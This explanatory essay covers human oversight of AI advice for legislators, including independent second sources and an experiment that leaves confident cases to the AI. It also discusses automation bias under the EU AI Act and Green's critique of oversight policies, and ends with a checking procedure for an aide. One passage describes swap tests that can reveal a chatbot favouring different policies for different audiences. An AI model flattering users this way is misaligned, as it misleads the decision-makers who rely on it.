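A second source can help people find errors in AI advice by showing which claims to check, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI briefing contains 100 yes-or-no claims, 10 of which are wrong, and a second source also gets 10 wrong. If the errors are independent, the two sources will typically share one error and disagree on 18 claims. An aide who settles all 18 correctly leaves one error in the briefing. If the second source is a similar model that shares six of the errors, the two will disagree on only eight claims, and six errors will remain even if the aide settles all eight correctly.

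Readers may also feel pressure to conform when several AIs agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured both this pressure and accuracy in an experiment where people made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs. A human expert may be more independent than a second chatbot, but costs more and may have used the same chatbot.

### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a person should decide every case, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky drop in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so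 about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

Call the AI's probability x, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing it. A person who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The machine should therefore decide alone when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the probability | Who should decide |
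|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | The AI |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | The AI |

These participants did worse than the AI whenever its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. They were therefore giving its advice too little weight, because people who used it perfectly would depart from it only when they knew better, and so would never do worse than the AI. The best rule was to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest with the AI's probability shown.

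The second stage tested this rule against the alternatives in a new set of 80,000 judgments.

| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

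Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases. Showing people the probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.44).

Participants underused the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. They had not planned this analysis, and an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite. One explanation Agarwal and colleagues offer is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves.

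Participants also made less effort when the AI's advice was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a 50% chance. This apparent complacency only modestly reduced the quality of their own judgments. A person can check less because the AI's advice is confident and still give that advice too little weight.

Having people decide every case sacrifices more accuracy when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people who saw its probability and decided every case would reach 83.0%, or about 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than the AI alone. The best rule for choosing which cases go to people would reach 86.7% and give them 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The calculation assumes that people would respond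 to GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

### Why the rule does not extend to contested votes

The rule requires a set of cases whose correct answers are already known. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI on about 42,000 statements that other people had already labelled true or false. Nobody has a similar list of past votes on rent control labelled right or wrong, because such votes depend on values as well as facts. An AI could estimate the chance that a bill will pass or that rents will rise, but "an 80% chance that yes is the correct vote" has no clear meaning.

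The experiment also used politically neutral statements and paid people for accuracy. The researchers point out that people with other goals, or with beliefs they want to protect, may behave differently. Legislators have both, and the software's supplier may too. Automating votes would also leave voters with no one to remove for a bad vote.

The rule could still help with the factual claims in a briefing. A legislature's research service could build an answer key for routine questions, such as whether a summary quotes a clause correctly, and let software clear the ones it handles reliably. The service should not rely on a chatbot's own statement of how sure it is. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.5% when the researchers asked it to state a probability in words and 73.3% when they calculated the probability from the model's internal scores. Labeling every statement true would have been about 66% accurate.

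### When less overreliance means more errors

A campaign against automation bias would probably have made Agarwal and colleagues' participants less accurate, since they already trusted the AI too little. A trial that measured only how people respond to wrong advice would not detect that loss of accuracy.

Suppose an office's staff answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI system that is right 90 times. They follow 85 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so they make 13 errors, 5 by rejecting right answers and 8 by accepting wrong ones. After a stern warning about AI, they follow 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so they make 18 + 4 = 22 errors. The warning halves the number of wrong answers they accept but raises their total errors by more than two thirds.

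A trial should report both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with German market listings, defines a separate measure for each. Tao's nuclear experiment tested only a false warning, so it could not measure how often people reject correct advice.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first named in any EU law.

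The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, a general chatbot that summarises bills for a member would probably not count as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty does not match the causes of the bias. It falls on the company that provides the system, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and accountability. A separate article requires that organisation to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. A provider might think a notice on the screen is enough. It might also push users towards too much distrust, because the Act does not name that error.

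Enforcement would also be hard, because a single bad decision seldom proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures can change with the evidence.

Military rules are looser. Kahn (2025) points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the 2023 declaration on military AI refers to automation bias. The declaration, which is not binding, asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems. Kahn thinks that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the human should not intervene. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the plane more safely than they do.

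Helming and Marsh give the most detailed advice for politicians and their staff in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, voluntary guidelines that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026. They advise users to treat each chatbot answer as a first draft that reflects choices the users did not make, and to keep a short record of what they accepted or challenged. One named person should answer for the work, and another should check the record. In a fictional example, an official lists the people a traffic policy affects before opening the chatbot, so that a colleague can later see what the chatbot changed.

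Helming and Marsh also recommend swap tests, in which the user repeats a question but states a different concern or audience, then compares the answers. If a chatbot favours congestion charges for an economist and buses for a trade unionist, it may be telling each what they want to hear.

These guidelines fit the experimental evidence better than either official rule. Making the list beforehand resembles answering before seeing the AI's advice, and the record requires people to justify accepting the advice as well as rejecting it. But nobody has tested the whole procedure, and staff may come to treat the record as a form to fill in afterwards.

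### Whether human review makes bad systems respectable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reads most research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies expect. The requirement still makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

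Later evidence supports both parts of the argument. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to rate legal decisions, and participants thought those made by an algorithm alone were less fair than those made by a human. Adding even a minimal human review closed the gap, although only partly among Black liberals. An agency could therefore win public approval by adding a human review that catches no errors.

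The reply is that human review works under some conditions, so the law should require them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups these conditions into three kinds: the system's technical design, the person who oversees it, and the environment they work in. The Colorado child-protection teams are one example of people adding something useful to a score. Another comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied cases where a court may rule for one side because the other has not responded. Reviewers checked each legal requirement with an AI assistant that was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

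These results suggest that Green's reading of the evidence is too pessimistic as a general rule, but they don't undermine Green's practical proposal, which would keep humans involved but require more of agencies. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public review and approval before starting. A legislature could fairly easily demand all this of agencies, but it would be both the user and the approver of its own chatbots. The US House's rule that a human must finalise legislation came with no evidence that such oversight works.

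### A checking procedure for a legislative office

Suppose a legislator will vote tomorrow on a bill requiring landlords to register their rental homes. A chatbot has written a six-page briefing with 40 factual claims, and an aide has two hours to check it. The times and findings in this example are invented.

| Step | Time | What the aide does and finds | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
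| Answer first | 10 min | Before opening the briefing, writes down whom the bill affects, a rough cost and what would change the member's vote | Mixed: it helped in some trials and failed in the psychiatric one |
| Pick the decisive claims | 10 min | Marks the 5 claims on which the vote could turn | None found |
| Check them at the source | 40 min | Looks up 4 of them. The briefing exempts landlords with fewer than ten homes, but clause 6 says fewer than three | Good for answers that are cheap to check |
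| Ask an independent source | 20 min | The fifth claim is a cost of $12 million a year. The legislature's fiscal office says $30 million, because it includes inspections | Indirect: the benefit depends on the sources making different errors |
| Run a swap test | 15 min | Asks for a briefing for an opponent of the bill, which warns that some landlords may sell up | None found |
| Record and review | 25 min | Notes what the office accepted and rejected, and why. A colleague reads the notes before the member sees the briefing | Some, from the accountability experiment in 2000 |

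The fiscal office's figure could still be wrong even though a human produced it, so the aide should check whether the bill requires inspections. If it doesn't, the chatbot's estimate may be the better one. The aide's office should also keep the notes and return to them when the real costs are known. After a few dozen briefings, it could count how often it accepted wrong claims and rejected right ones, and learn whether its staff need to trust the chatbot less or more.

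An aide with only 20 minutes should use them to check the decisive claims that have a clause or page number to look up. In this example, those checks would have caught the mistake about exempt landlords but not the missing inspections.
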